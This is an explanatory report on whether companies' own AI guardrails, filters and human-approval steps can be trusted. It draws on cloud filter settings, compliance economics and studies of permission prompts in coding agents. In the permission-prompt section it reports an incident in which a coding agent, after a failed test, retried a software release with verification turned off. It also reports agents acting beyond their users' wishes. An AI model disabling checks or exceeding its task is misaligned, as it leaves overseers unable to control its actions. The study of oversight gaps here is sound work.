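# Can deployer-operated AI safety checks be trusted without external verification?

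## What is a deployer-operated safety check, and what can an outsider see of it?

A deployer-operated safety check is a control that a company places around an AI system it has put into use. The same company runs the check, adjusts it and can remove it. This company, the *deployer*, might be a shop with a chat assistant or a software firm whose engineers work with a coding agent, a program in which an AI model writes and runs code with some independence. The *developer* is the organisation that trained the model, and sometimes one company is both. Most of these checks are *guardrails*, programs outside the model that inspect its inputs, its outputs or the actions it proposes, and that can block, change or flag them. A step at which a person must approve an action serves the same purpose.

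Customers and regulators who rely on such a check usually have only the deployer's word that it exists. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) points out that someone who uses an agent over the internet cannot verify whether it runs a guardrail, and that a deployer may skip or misconfigure one through negligence or malice. Other industries have had the same problem for decades, especially in pollution control and workplace safety, where firms measure and report on their own conduct.

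### One request, step by step

Suppose a retailer runs a support agent that can look up orders and issue refunds, and a customer writes that a parcel never came.

The message goes first to the retailer's own application, which passes it to a model, often on a cloud service. An input filter may scan it on the way. On Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, the filter checks the message against all the policies the retailer has chosen, in parallel, according to Amazon's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*. If the message triggers a policy, Bedrock discards whatever the model has generated, and the customer gets a refusal that the retailer wrote in advance.

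If the message passes, the model reads it together with the retailer's standing instructions. The developer is responsible for what training put into the model. The retailer picked the model and wrote the instructions.

The model then proposes an action, such as a £40 refund, through a tool call, which is a request for other software to do something. In Foundry, the AI service on Microsoft's Azure cloud, a guardrail can scan the user's input, the tool call, the tool's response and the final output. Microsoft still labels the two tool checks as previews. Checking the tool's response matters because text from outside, such as a delivery note or a web page, can carry planted instructions. The retailer might also want an employee to approve any refund above a certain sum, but the retailer itself would set the sum and train the employee.

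An output filter checks the reply before the customer sees it, and can block it or mask personal data. Finally, the deployer may log the call. According to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*, Bedrock does not log model calls until the deployer turns logging on, and then sends the records only to storage in the deployer's own account.

The retailer therefore controls nearly everything on this path except the model's training and the inner workings of a rented filter. The filter can also change while the retailer is using it, because AWS automatically updates the models behind its filters. AWS advises deployers to keep testing.

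### Kinds of guardrail and their settings

The simplest kind of deployer-operated safety check is a classifier, a model that sorts text into safe and unsafe. Meta's Llama Guard is an open classifier that anyone can download, so deployers can control its settings without going through another firm. Deployers need further software to connect a classifier to a chat model, and Open Data Hub's *Enabling AI safety with Guardrails* documents one such tool, the Guardrails Orchestrator. The deployer chooses whether each detector reads inputs, outputs or both, and sets the score that triggers it (0.5 is the suggested starting point). For some detectors, the deployer also chooses which of the classifier's labels count as safe.

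NeMo Guardrails is NVIDIA's framework for writing rules around a model. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* distinguishes checks by where they act. For example, input rails examine the user's message before the model receives it, and retrieval rails filter the documents that the system fetches as background. Each rail is an entry in a configuration file. In a quick-start example from Mintlify, a documentation host, one line adds a content check on inputs and another adds one on outputs. Anyone who can edit the file can delete either line without changing how the customer's screen looks.

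Cloud providers offer content filters whose strictness customers can adjust. Amazon Bedrock's filter assigns text a low, medium or high confidence of being harmful. AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists four settings: High blocks text at all three confidence levels, Medium blocks medium and high, Low blocks only high, and None blocks nothing. Azure's filter grades text by severity instead, and by default it blocks violent, hateful, sexual and self-harm content of medium severity or worse. Any customer may raise or lower that threshold. According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, customers need Microsoft's approval to turn the filter off or have it flag content without blocking it.

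That approval rule is unusual in giving an outsider a real say in a deployer's settings. However, it does not cover the filter for jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions), which any customer can turn off, and the filter for instructions hidden in documents is off until the customer turns it on. The two clouds also have different defaults. Azure attaches a default guardrail to a model unless the customer picks another. On Bedrock, a guardrail normally acts only when the deployer's code names it in the call to the model. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* says that, "If a guardrail is used", it will evaluate prompts and answers.

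Coding agents have permission prompts. In Manual mode, Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, asks the user before most commands and file edits. In Anthropic's example, the agent asks to run a test suite, and the user can answer yes, no, or yes and don't ask again. The last answer saves a rule that applies to later sessions in the same code repository, so one click can permanently turn off a check. A bypass mode skips nearly all prompts. Anthropic recommends it only inside isolated machines, and an administrator can disable it for a whole company.

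Whether "human approval" means that a person reviews a coding agent's actions depends on the agent's mode. In recent versions of Claude Code, interactive sessions start by default in auto mode, where, according to Anthropic, a second model reviews actions in the user's place. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, still asks the user for approval by default, but OpenAI also offers a reviewer agent and a policy named `never`, under which Codex does not ask for approval.

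Larger deployers can stop their own teams from changing some of these settings. Since April 2026, a head office has been able to impose one guardrail on every Bedrock call in all its accounts, as AWS announced in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails supports cross-account safeguards with centralized control and management*. Microsoft's guardrail policies set minimum controls across a subscription. These tools work well against a careless team, but an outsider still has to take the word of the head office, which may itself be careless or dishonest and can exempt particular models or withdraw the policy.

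### How a check fails to apply

None of the following takes an attacker. Each is a matter of configuration, and most have a legitimate use.

- The deployer never installed the check, or installed it where it has no effect. Foundry's guardrails do not cover audio models such as Whisper, or agents built outside Microsoft's own agent service.
- Someone switched it off, or left it in a test setting. Bedrock has a detect mode, in which the guardrail examines everything, reports what it finds and blocks nothing. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* presents it as a way to try out a policy before launch. A team that forgets to leave it has a guardrail that runs on every request and stops none.
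- Someone loosened the threshold, perhaps after complaints about blocked orders.
- It runs on only part of the traffic. Deployers can mark passages for Bedrock to check, and AWS's *Apply tags to user input to filter content* states that the guardrail then ignores everything outside the tags. A connector from the software firm Kong, which links AWS's filters to other systems, guards inputs only unless the deployer changes a setting, according to Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy*. For code generation, HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Best practices for applying Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to code generation workflows* recommends checking less often or scanning only high-risk content. A deployer can equally write its own code to check one request in ten.
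- The check times out and the request goes through anyway. Engineers call this failing open. Some gateway products leave the choice to the deployer. Claude Code's auto mode fails closed: if the server returns no verdict on an action, the agent does not perform it. A related setting on Bedrock sends text to the user while the scan is still going on, so that, as AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* acknowledges, inappropriate passages may arrive before the filter catches them.
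- A new product route lacks it. The sample configuration for Open Data Hub's tool includes a route called "passthrough" with no detectors on it. On Foundry an agent's own guardrail replaces the one on its model completely, so a team that builds an agent on a well-guarded model, and gives it a guardrail without a tool-call control, ends up with tool calls that nothing scans.

These failures reduce *coverage*, the share of requests or actions on which a guardrail ran. If a retailer handles 900,000 requests through its website, where the filter always runs, and 100,000 through a new phone app launched without one, coverage is 90 per cent. The filter's own dashboard will show 900,000 requests received and 900,000 checked, which looks like 100 per cent. A guardrail has no record of requests that never reached it, so the total has to come from another source, such as the model provider's bill or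 the application's traffic count. Coverage can also differ between points on the path. For example, it might be complete for inputs and zero for tool calls.

### Installed, ran, works

"We have guardrails" can mean that a check is installed, that it ran on a particular request, or that it works. People often confuse these claims, but evidence for one is poor evidence for the others.

A configuration file or a look at the deployer's control panel is enough to show that a check is *installed*, but only at that moment. Microsoft says that a new guardrail assignment on Foundry takes effect immediately, and changing it back presumably does too. The model's setting also doesn't show which guardrail applied to a particular request, because a single call can include a header that names a different guardrail and overrides the setting.

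To show that a check *ran*, the deployer needs a record for each request, with the guardrail's version and settings, and some reason to believe nobody edited the record afterwards. Such records can exist. Azure can return the filter's findings with each answer, but it sends them to the deployer's application, and the customer sees them only if the deployer passes them on. Open Data Hub's tool can export traces and metrics, but both are off by default. Jin and colleagues propose stronger evidence, a hardware-signed statement that a given guardrail processed a given response.

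Finding out whether a check works requires measuring its error rates on examples with known answers. Jin and colleagues ran Llama Guard 3 on ToxicChat, a public set of chat messages. It caught 54 of every 100 unsafe items (a recall of 0.54), and about four in ten of its alarms were false (a precision of 0.59). This is one older classifier on one dataset, and a newer filter tuned to a retailer's traffic may do much better. Still, the result shows that a check can run and miss much of the unsafe content. If unsafe requests are spread evenly over the retailer's website and app, the share it catches is coverage times recall, here 0.90 × 0.54, or about 49 per cent. Jin and colleagues warn against advertising proof that a guardrail ran as proof of safety.

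A claim that a check "works" should also specify which failures it catches. Burt, Maietta and Posniewski, in *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why*, argue that filters catch obvious, predefined categories of content but miss things like plausible but wrong medical or financial guidance. All three work for Luminos.AI, which has an interest in selling more than filters, but their point is sound. A retailer's hate-speech filter may be excellent and still do nothing to stop the agent from misstating the refund policy. They advise governance teams to ask what evidence there is that the guardrails work reliably, and what happens when they fail.

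Who can get at this evidence depends on where they stand.

| Claim | Customer | Model's developer | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed | The deployer's statement, and perhaps an occasional refusal message | Nothing, unless it also supplies or hosts the guardrail | Settings and their history, if it has the power to demand them |
| Ran on this request | Nothing, unless the deployer passes on the filter's result | The model's own inputs and outputs, if it hosts the model | The deployer's log, if the deployer kept one |
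| Works | Personal experience of a few conversations | Its own tests of guardrails that it supplies | The deployer's test results, or tests of its own if it has access |

A refusal is only weak evidence to the customer that a filter ran, because models also refuse requests without one. An ordinary answer looks the same whether the filter passed it or never ran. The model's developer sees nothing if the deployer downloaded the model. If the deployer calls the model through the developer's service, the developer sees what enters and leaves the model, but not any filter on the deployer's side.

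The cloud platform, which may be neither the developer nor the deployer, often has the best view of these checks. It holds the settings of the guardrails it rents out. Microsoft also monitors its Azure OpenAI service for signs of misuse, separately from the filters, and authorised employees may read prompts and answers that its systems have flagged. But that monitoring looks for breaches of Microsoft's terms, and it doesn't cover a filter or approval step on the retailer's own servers.

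### Forms of monitoring, and where to look for evidence

There are several established ways to check whether a firm does what it claims. In *self-monitoring*, the firm measures its own compliance and reports the result, as when a factory samples its waste water and sends the figures to the authorities. A deployer that counts its own blocked requests and publishes the total is also self-monitoring. A *self-audit* is a review that the firm carries out or commissions for itself, as when a restaurant chain sends one of its managers to check hygiene in its kitchens. In a *third-party audit*, an outside firm examines the company, as accountants do with its accounts, although the company may well choose and pay the accountants. An *inspection* is a visit from a public authority, such as a food safety officer, with or without notice. Third-party audits and inspections are forms of *external verification*,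 a check by someone the firm does not control.

Pollution and workplace safety are the best-studied cases of firms reporting on themselves. The main American laws date from the early 1970s, so researchers have about fifty years of self-reported discharges and injuries to examine. They can often compare a firm's report with evidence the firm did not produce. For example, a chemist can sample the river below the outfall, and a hospital has its own record of a crushed hand. An independent second measurement like this is a *back-check*, and without one nobody can tell an accurate low number from a false one. Regulators have also changed the rules for some firms and not for others, which lets researchers estimate the effects of audits and inspections.

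The comparison is weakest on what an outsider can see. Waste leaves a trace in the river whether or not the factory reports it. But if a guardrail fails to run on a harmless request, nothing changes outside the deployer's systems. If the request is harmful, the person harmed cannot tell whether the guardrail missed it or was off. A guardrail setting can also change between two requests, while a treatment plant takes time to build or dismantle, so an inspector who finds the guardrail on in the morning learns very little about whether it was on the night before.

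## Why would a deployer skip a check or overstate it?

A guardrail costs its deployer money and annoys some customers, and outsiders usually don't notice if it is off. Economists have studied this kind of choice since the 1960s, mostly in crime, tax and pollution. Becker (1974) assumed in *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, that a person commits an offence if the expected benefit exceeds what they could gain by using the same time and resources elsewhere. On this view, offenders have the same basic motives as other people but different costs and benefits.

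Heyes (2000), in *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, a survey of the research, gives the version for firms. Let *c* be the cost of complying, *p* the chance that the authorities catch and fine a violator, and *F* the fine. A firm that cares only about its average profit complies if

*c* ≤ *pF*

and otherwise takes the risk. Compliance costs vary from firm to firm, so a higher *p* or a higher *F* brings more of them into line.

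The chance *p* is the combined probability that a deployer is examined, caught and fined. If a regulator examines one deployer in five, spots a missing guardrail half the time and fines one in five of those it catches, *p* is only 2 per cent. For a risk-neutral firm, doubling the fine has the same effect as doubling *p*. Firms that dislike risk behave better than the formula predicts. Sandmo (2002), in *Efficient Environmental Policy with Imperfect Compliance*, showed that they report more of their pollution than risk-neutral firms facing the same odds.

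### A guardrail in invented figures

Suppose the retailer with the support agent handles a million requests a year and tells customers that a filter checks every reply. All the figures below are invented.

| Cost of running the filter | Assumption | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Fee | 0.2p per request | £2,000 |
| Added delay | In 2 of every 1,000 requests the customer gives up, at £4 of lost profit | £8,000 |
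| Wrongly blocked customers | 5 of every 1,000 requests go to a human agent, at £4 each | £20,000 |
| Total | | £30,000 |

The fee is the smallest item, so cheaper filters alone would not remove the temptation to skip the check.

Now suppose the fine for falsely claiming to run the filter is £500,000. Running the filter pays if *p* is at least 30,000 / 500,000, or 6 per cent. If *p* is 2 per cent, the expected fine is £10,000, and skipping the filter leaves the retailer £20,000 a year better off on average. To remove that advantage, the regulator would have to triple either the chance of a fine, to 6 per cent, or the fine itself, to £1.5 million.

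Regulators cannot always raise fines that far, and Heyes lists legal caps, political limits and the firm's own wealth as reasons. A start-up with only £200,000 cannot lose more than that, so its break-even chance rises to 15 per cent. Large companies can limit their losses in a similar way by putting their riskiest activities into a subsidiary with few assets, and Heyes cites evidence that American firms did this with environmental risks.

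How the fine scales with the violation also matters. If the retailer would pay £500,000 whether the filter missed 1 per cent of requests or all of them, it would have no reason to limit the violation once it had decided to break the rule. Making the fine proportional to the shortfall helps, but a violator may still have no reason to respond to a stricter standard. Harford (1987), in *Self-Reporting of Pollution and the Firm’s Behavior under Imperfectly Enforceable Regulations*, modelled a firm that faces both a pollution standard and a duty to report, and found that when the fine is proportional to the excess, a stricter standard does not change how much a violating firm pollutes. By the same logic, raising the required coverage from 95 to 99 per cent would not change the behaviour of a deployer that is already well below 95.

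Overstating a check is a separate decision from skipping it. Sandmo treats a firm's emissions and its statement about them as two choices. In his simplest case, a firm pays tax on the emissions it declares and faces a fixed chance of inspection and a fixed penalty for each undeclared unit. It then declares everything or nothing. If the penalty per unit rises with the amount undeclared, the firm declares only part of its emissions. A retailer with 90 per cent coverage might likewise claim either 90 or 100 per cent if the penalty per unit is fixed, and something in between if it rises. Sandmo also found that, in this setting, a higher chance of inspection made the firm's reports more accurate without reducing its pollution, because the tax alone determined how much it emitted. Inspections might similarly make deployers' statements about their guardrails more accurate without leading them to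 add any.

A deployer can also lower *p* itself. Heyes describes firms that invest in making themselves hard to inspect, for example by adding clean dummy sections to a plant so that an inspector is less likely to find the illegal outlet. A deployer could do this with little effort by running its filter on the public website, where anyone can test it, and leaving it off a route that only business customers use. In Heyes's own model, more thorough inspections lead firms to choose plant that is easier to inspect, while more frequent inspections lead them to choose plant that is harder to inspect.

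### When owning up pays

Many regulators ask firms to report their own violations, and the same arithmetic shows when firms will do so. In Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, a violator who comes forward pays a reduced penalty *r*, and one who keeps quiet faces the full fine with probability *p*. The violator discloses if

*r* ≤ *pF*.

If the regulator halves the fine for deployers that come forward, *r* is £250,000. The retailer that has skipped its filter would pay that for disclosing, against an expected £10,000 for staying silent, so it stays silent. However large the full fine is, halving it brings disclosure only if *p* is at least 50 per cent. But the retailer would have run the filter in the first place if *p* were above 6 per cent, so the offer has no effect on anyone who skips this filter on purpose.

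A reduced penalty for disclosure might matter to a retailer that discovers an accident, such as a phone app that went live without the filter. Even then, if the chance of being caught, *p*, is 20 per cent, staying silent costs £100,000 on average, compared with £250,000 for disclosing. At the original 2 per cent, the regulator would have to cut the £500,000 penalty by 98 per cent, to £10,000, before disclosure made financial sense.

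Kaplow and Shavell recommend setting *r* equal to *pF* or just below it. Violators then come forward, and deterrence hardly changes because they pay about what they could have expected to pay anyway. The regulator saves the cost of finding them. In the example, the retailer would still skip the filter, pay its £10,000 and keep the other £20,000, but the regulator would know about it. In a 1993 model that Heyes summarises, Malik found that with self-reporting the regulator needs to audit firms less often but punishes them more often.

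Discounts for disclosure can also be too large. If disclosure costs nothing, a deployer can skip the check, admit it and keep skipping it, unless the regulator also makes it fix the problem. How firms respond to such offers in practice is an empirical question. Inspection errors also make disclosure less attractive. If an inspector misses a third of violations, the most a firm will pay to disclose falls by a third.

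Heavy fines can reduce compliance when failures are accidental. Livernois and McKenna (1996), in *Truth or Consequences?*, found that under plausible conditions lower fines for non-compliance produce higher compliance. Heyes explains the mechanism with a pollution-control machine that sometimes comes unplugged. A firm that reports the fault also has to plug the machine back in. If the fine for the fault is too high, firms hide it and leave the machine off. Similarly, a deployer that finds a guardrail accidentally left in test mode could leave it there, since switching it back on may create a dated record of how long it was off.

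### What the model leaves out

The biggest omission for AI guardrails is the harm a failed check does to the deployer itself. Suppose the retailer's filter also stops £25,000 a year of refunds the agent should not have made. The filter's net cost falls to £5,000, and running it pays once *p* reaches 1 per cent, so at 2 per cent the retailer runs it without any change in the law. An outsider therefore has more reason to trust a deployer's word about a check that protects the deployer's own money than about one that protects strangers, such as a filter that stops the agent from helping someone harass a third person.

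Liability to customers is like a second fine, with its own probability of being imposed. The customer has to notice the harm, connect it to the missing check and prove that the check was off, and the best evidence for that is usually in the deployer's logs. Insurance could help if insurers asked for evidence of what the checks cover before setting a price. Otherwise it would weaken the deployer's incentive to run them, because the insurer would pay for part of the damage.

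Reputation might matter more than fines to a well-known company. Heyes describes how customers, employees and investors can shame firms into complying, but only if they find out about violations. The evidence that good conduct pays is also weaker than people often claim. Telle (2006), in *It Pays to be Green*, reviewed studies linking firms' environmental performance to their economic performance and concluded that the studies' methods could not support the claim that being green pays.

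Some people simply tell the truth. According to Heyes, statistical models of reporting typically predict that some firms would report even without enforcement, and some standard results no longer hold once a minority of firms is routinely honest. A study he cites attributes much of the variation in honest reporting to the character of top managers. Engineers who regard removing a safety check as bad practice would have a similar effect. But norms can erode. Heyes also cites work suggesting that people comply more readily when those around them do, and that coercion can crowd out their willingness to do the right thing voluntarily.

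Neglect fits the model worst. The formula describes a firm that knows its costs and odds and then chooses, but many of the failures in the previous section happen because nobody was looking. Kaplow and Shavell's condition also assumes that violators know what they have done, whereas a deployer that has never measured its coverage has nothing to disclose. If the law punishes known failures more harshly than unnoticed ones, that deployer has a reason not to start measuring. Fines can still reduce neglect, but only by making it worthwhile for deployers to look for failures.

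### The Harrington paradox

In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington noted that American firms were thought to comply with pollution rules much of the time, even though inspections were rare and most states seldom imposed penalties for the violations they found. Economists call this the *Harrington paradox*, because if fines were the main reason to comply, firms that face few inspections and small penalties should break the rules most of the time. In one of Harrington's examples, as Heyes reports it, Connecticut recorded about 800 violations in an average year and penalised 21 of them, by an average of $221. The expected penalty for a recorded violation was therefore about $6.

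If the paradox is real, it is good news for anyone relying on deployers' word, because firms would often be complying when the formula predicts they won't. Economists have offered several explanations that still assume firms are self-interested. Harrington's was that regulators sort firms by their record. A firm that passed its last inspection isn't fined for failing the next one, but it moves into a group that faces the maximum penalty. Firms in that group comply to get out of it, so the threat works even though the regulator hardly ever carries it out. *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) reports a laboratory test of this scheme, in which participants' compliance changed less sharply than the theory predicts.

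*Regulatory dealing* (Heyes and Rickman, 1999) suggests another explanation, that regulators overlook some violations in exchange for compliance elsewhere. Suppose a firm has two plants, and at each plant compliance costs 15 and the largest possible fine is 10. If the regulator fines every violation, the firm violates at both plants and pays 20. If the regulator offers to ignore violations at one plant in exchange for compliance at the other, the firm accepts and pays 15. It then complies at one plant instead of neither, and pays no fines.

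It is also possible that there was never much of a paradox to explain. In *A dissolving paradox*, Nyborg and Telle (2004) examined inspections by the Norwegian Pollution Control Authority between 1992 and 2002. At first sight the records fit Harrington's description. The authority averaged one inspection every 27 months for firms that had to file yearly reports, and it considered prosecution after only about 3 per cent of inspections, yet serious violations seldom lasted.

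But from 1997, when the authority began to record violations directly, 79 per cent of inspections found at least one, and 93 per cent of the firms inspected had at least one during the period. Most were minor, and many concerned internal routines rather than emissions. Only 12 per cent of inspections found a major violation. Firms that reported serious violations usually improved, and 13 per cent had them again in their next report, about the same as the share among all reports.

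Minor violations are common and persistent serious ones are rare, much as Becker's theory predicts given the penalties. The authority normally sends a violator a warning letter first and takes no further action if the firm shows that it has fixed the problem. A firm that ignores the warning faces a real threat of prosecution, with fines that have exceeded half a million euros and a maximum sentence of 15 years in prison.

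Nyborg and Telle do not claim that this holds outside Norway, and the inspectors visited risky and suspect firms more often, which raises the 79 per cent figure. They make a stronger case against the older evidence, pointing out that several later papers rest on Harrington's article or its sources, and that his main source contains evidence of widespread violations. In the journal version, *Firms’ Compliance to Environmental Regulation* (2006), they call the paradox a hypothesis rather than an established fact. Official compliance figures also deserve caution. Heyes notes that agencies usually count a firm as compliant until they can show otherwise, and he cites a 1979 estimate by Congress's audit office that only 3 per cent of the pollution sources officially in full compliance with air pollution limits really were.

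For AI deployers, the Norwegian results suggest that small lapses, such as a loosened threshold or an unguarded route, would be common under light enforcement even if outright fraud were rare. The results also depend on violations lasting long enough for an inspector to find them. Norwegian inspectors concentrate on equipment, maintenance and routines, which a manager cannot easily fake during a visit of several days, and after a warning the firm has to document that it has fixed the fault. Nyborg and Telle contrast this with pouring hazardous liquid into a river for five minutes a month, which an inspection every other year would almost never catch. Switching off a guardrail on busy weekends is much more like the dumping. Warnings would still work against a deployer that never installed a filter, or that has no procedure for approving changes to its filter.

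### Why an honest deployer might want proof

Even if many deployers would resist outside checking, those that pay for guardrails have a reason to want it, because customers often cannot tell them apart from deployers that don't.

Suppose two companies run support agents for retailers, and both say that a filter checks every reply. The first company spends £30,000 a year on the filter, and the second has switched it off. A retailer would pay £40,000 a year extra for an agent that had the filter. But if it thinks only half of such claims are true, it will pay either company just £20,000 extra. The honest company then loses £10,000 a year on its filter, while the other makes £20,000 from a filter it doesn't run. As honest companies stop running their filters, retailers discount the claim further and the extra payment shrinks towards nothing, a process economists call *adverse selection*.

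Proof that the filter ran would let the honest company charge the full £40,000. It would be £10,000 ahead after paying for the filter, before the cost of the proof. If the proof cost more than £10,000 a year, the company would do better to drop both the filter and the claim. Proof is worthless if the second company can get it too, for example from an auditor who passes everyone.

Proof can also protect an honest deployer from false accusations. Kaplow and Shavell considered inspectors who sometimes find violations that did not occur. In their best scheme, everyone who is guilty has already come forward and paid a reduced penalty, so only innocent people receive the full fine. Real regulators will never get every violator to confess, but a deployer with reliable records of each check can answer a false accusation better than one that can only say it ran the checks.

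This commercial interest is limited, because customers will pay extra only for checks that benefit them. A retailer may value a filter that stops wrong refunds, but care much less about one that stops the agent from helping a customer harass somebody else. An honest deployer gains little in the market by proving that it runs the second kind of check. Outside verification can still help it by making its competitors bear the same costs, but only if verification is compulsory.

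## What is known about how AI deployers run and report their checks?

Deployers hold most of the data needed to measure how often their checks run, and they often have reasons to keep it private. The closest thing to a direct measurement covers permission prompts in coding agents and comes from a developer that can see how customers use its product. The other evidence is indirect and covers what agent makers publish about safety, how employers responded to a law requiring them to publish audits, and how accidents came to light.

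### Permission prompts in practice

Anthropic released usage figures for Claude Code in August 2026, when it was about to make auto mode the default. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97 per cent of permission prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, which skips nearly all of these prompts. About 62 per cent of users had at some point used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on shell commands, which can run programs or delete files. Nearly half had written a standing rule that let certain shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules allowed almost any command.

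A 97 per cent approval rate could be reasonable, since most of what a coding agent proposes is harmless. Anthropic suspects that users approve requests out of habit, noting that they reject 39 per cent of Claude's plans but only 3 per cent of its permission requests. However, a plan gives people more to disagree with. The bypass figure is harder to justify, though some of those sessions may have run on isolated machines, where an agent can do less damage.

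People also loosen the controls as they get used to the agent. The AI news site The Decoder reported that, in an earlier Anthropic study, new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and more experienced users gave it more freedom.

When people do see a permission prompt, they often fail to reject a dangerous command. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a plainly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Only 143 of them, or 13.6 per cent, rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The classifier behind auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

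Anthropic was making the case for its own product, and the testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than an engineer whose files are at stake. But even if engineers were three times as attentive, they would still approve more than half of such commands. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) summarises an experiment by Yan with a similar result. In it, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work, and they explicitly approved most of the actions that overstepped the agent's task.

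Multiplying coverage by recall, as in the retailer example, gives a rough estimate of how much protection human approval offered. If a quarter of sessions run without approval prompts, and people reject 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands in the rest, approval stops about 10 per cent of dangerous commands (0.75 × 0.136). This figure is only illustrative, because it assumes that dangerous commands are equally common in both kinds of session and that engineers behave like the testers.

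Auto mode probably does better than that, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully. In one example from the company's internal incident log, a command to release new software failed a preliminary test, and the agent decided by itself to try again with an option that turns verification off.

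### What people say about their own reviewing

In surveys, people describe themselves as more careful than the testers were. Salerno and colleagues surveyed software practitioners who use agents. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, about a third said they skim them, and 20.6 per cent said they approve by default. About a third also said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that reviewing defeats the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

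Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers about seven types of agent action, including reading secret files and running destructive commands. Of these developers, 64 per cent often approved at least one type without close review. So did 61 per cent of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. For six of the seven types, the 65 respondents who worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm were more likely than the others to approve without close review.

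Neither survey used a representative sample. Wu and colleagues recruited mainly through LinkedIn and a paid survey panel, and discarded more than half of the responses because they appeared careless, duplicated or automated. Still, respondents had little apparent reason to exaggerate their own carelessness.

These habits matter to outsiders because the deployer may not know about them either. A software firm can tell its customers in good faith that its engineers must approve every risky action, while the engineers click through the prompts or turn them off. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 63 per cent of respondents said they required approval or warnings before risky actions, but only 20 per cent logged or audited what their agents did.

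### When the log doesn't show who approved

A deployer that keeps logs may still be unable to show that a person approved an action. Langfuse, a tool that software teams use to record and inspect what their AI applications do, includes its own agent. The agent could take some actions without asking anyone if they matched a list of permitted actions or a rule tied to the user's role. Until a fix in 2026, the code that made these decisions logged nothing, so the records did not show whether a person or a rule had approved an action.

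Langfuse now records whether each action was approved explicitly by a person, by permission given in the conversation, or automatically under a policy. The fix did not change which actions the agent may take without asking.

Retire.js, a program that scans software for known vulnerabilities, had a similar gap. One option turns off the security check on the connection it uses to download its list of vulnerabilities, and its reports used to look the same whether the option was on or off. Its maintainer has fixed this too. Two cases don't show how common the problem is, but anyone who relies on an agent's log should first find out whether it separates human approvals from automatic ones.

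### What agent makers publish

Customers rarely see logs and have to rely on what companies publish. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected public information on 30 widely used agents up to the end of 2025. They looked for eight kinds of safety information about each agent, including its guardrails, its isolation from other systems and any outside testing. Of the resulting 240 entries, 135 were empty.

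The researchers found no documented guardrails for nine of the agents, no results from the company's own safety tests for 25, and no information about third-party testing for 23. The companies had four weeks to correct the entries, but only four companies made substantive comments. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight categories, while the agents from Moonshot AI and Manus had information in one.

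Platforms on which businesses build their own agents are the products most like the retailer's support agent, and they had some of the biggest gaps. About 66 per cent of the safety entries for enterprise products were empty, compared with 44 per cent for chat products. Builder platforms such as Zapier and Salesforce generally offer customers guardrails as optional modules. On HubSpot's platform, the business decides whether an agent's actions need approval. Approval is on by default, but an agent that starts automatically, for example when a record changes, can run in the background without it. Even if HubSpot disclosed everything, a shopper would therefore not know which settings a particular shop had chosen.

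An empty entry is only weak evidence that a check is missing. Staufer and colleagues read public documents but did not test the agents' behavior, and they label information they could not find differently from features they confirmed were absent. A company may run a good filter without describing it, perhaps to avoid helping attackers, or it may describe a filter that its customers never turn on.

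### New York's hiring law

Under New York City's Local Law 144, employers that use certain automated tools to help decide whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor test the tools for racial and gender bias every year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tools. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023. The law gives some idea of what happens when deployers must publish evidence but can largely decide for themselves whether the duty applies to them, although a bias audit is a periodic test rather than a guardrail.

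The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers using the same software can have different duties, depending on how much weight each says it gives the score.

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for the required documents as a job seeker would. In October and November 2023, the students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. Most of these employers had recently hired Cornell University graduates. The researchers then checked what the students had found and contacted the employers.

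| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice to candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

These percentages do not show how many employers complied. An employer with no audit on its website might not use such a tool, might have decided that the law does not cover its tool, might still be looking for an auditor, or might be breaking the law. An outsider cannot tell which, a situation Wright and colleagues call *null compliance*. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company that used such tools elsewhere had avoided using them for jobs in New York, so the law had at least changed its behavior.

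Some employers seem to have paid for audits and then kept them private. Several auditors interviewed for a companion study said that clients had declined to post audits of tools covered by the law. The published results were also unusually good. Audits report an *impact ratio*, the rate at which a tool selects members of one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues examined were below 0.8, although auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that.

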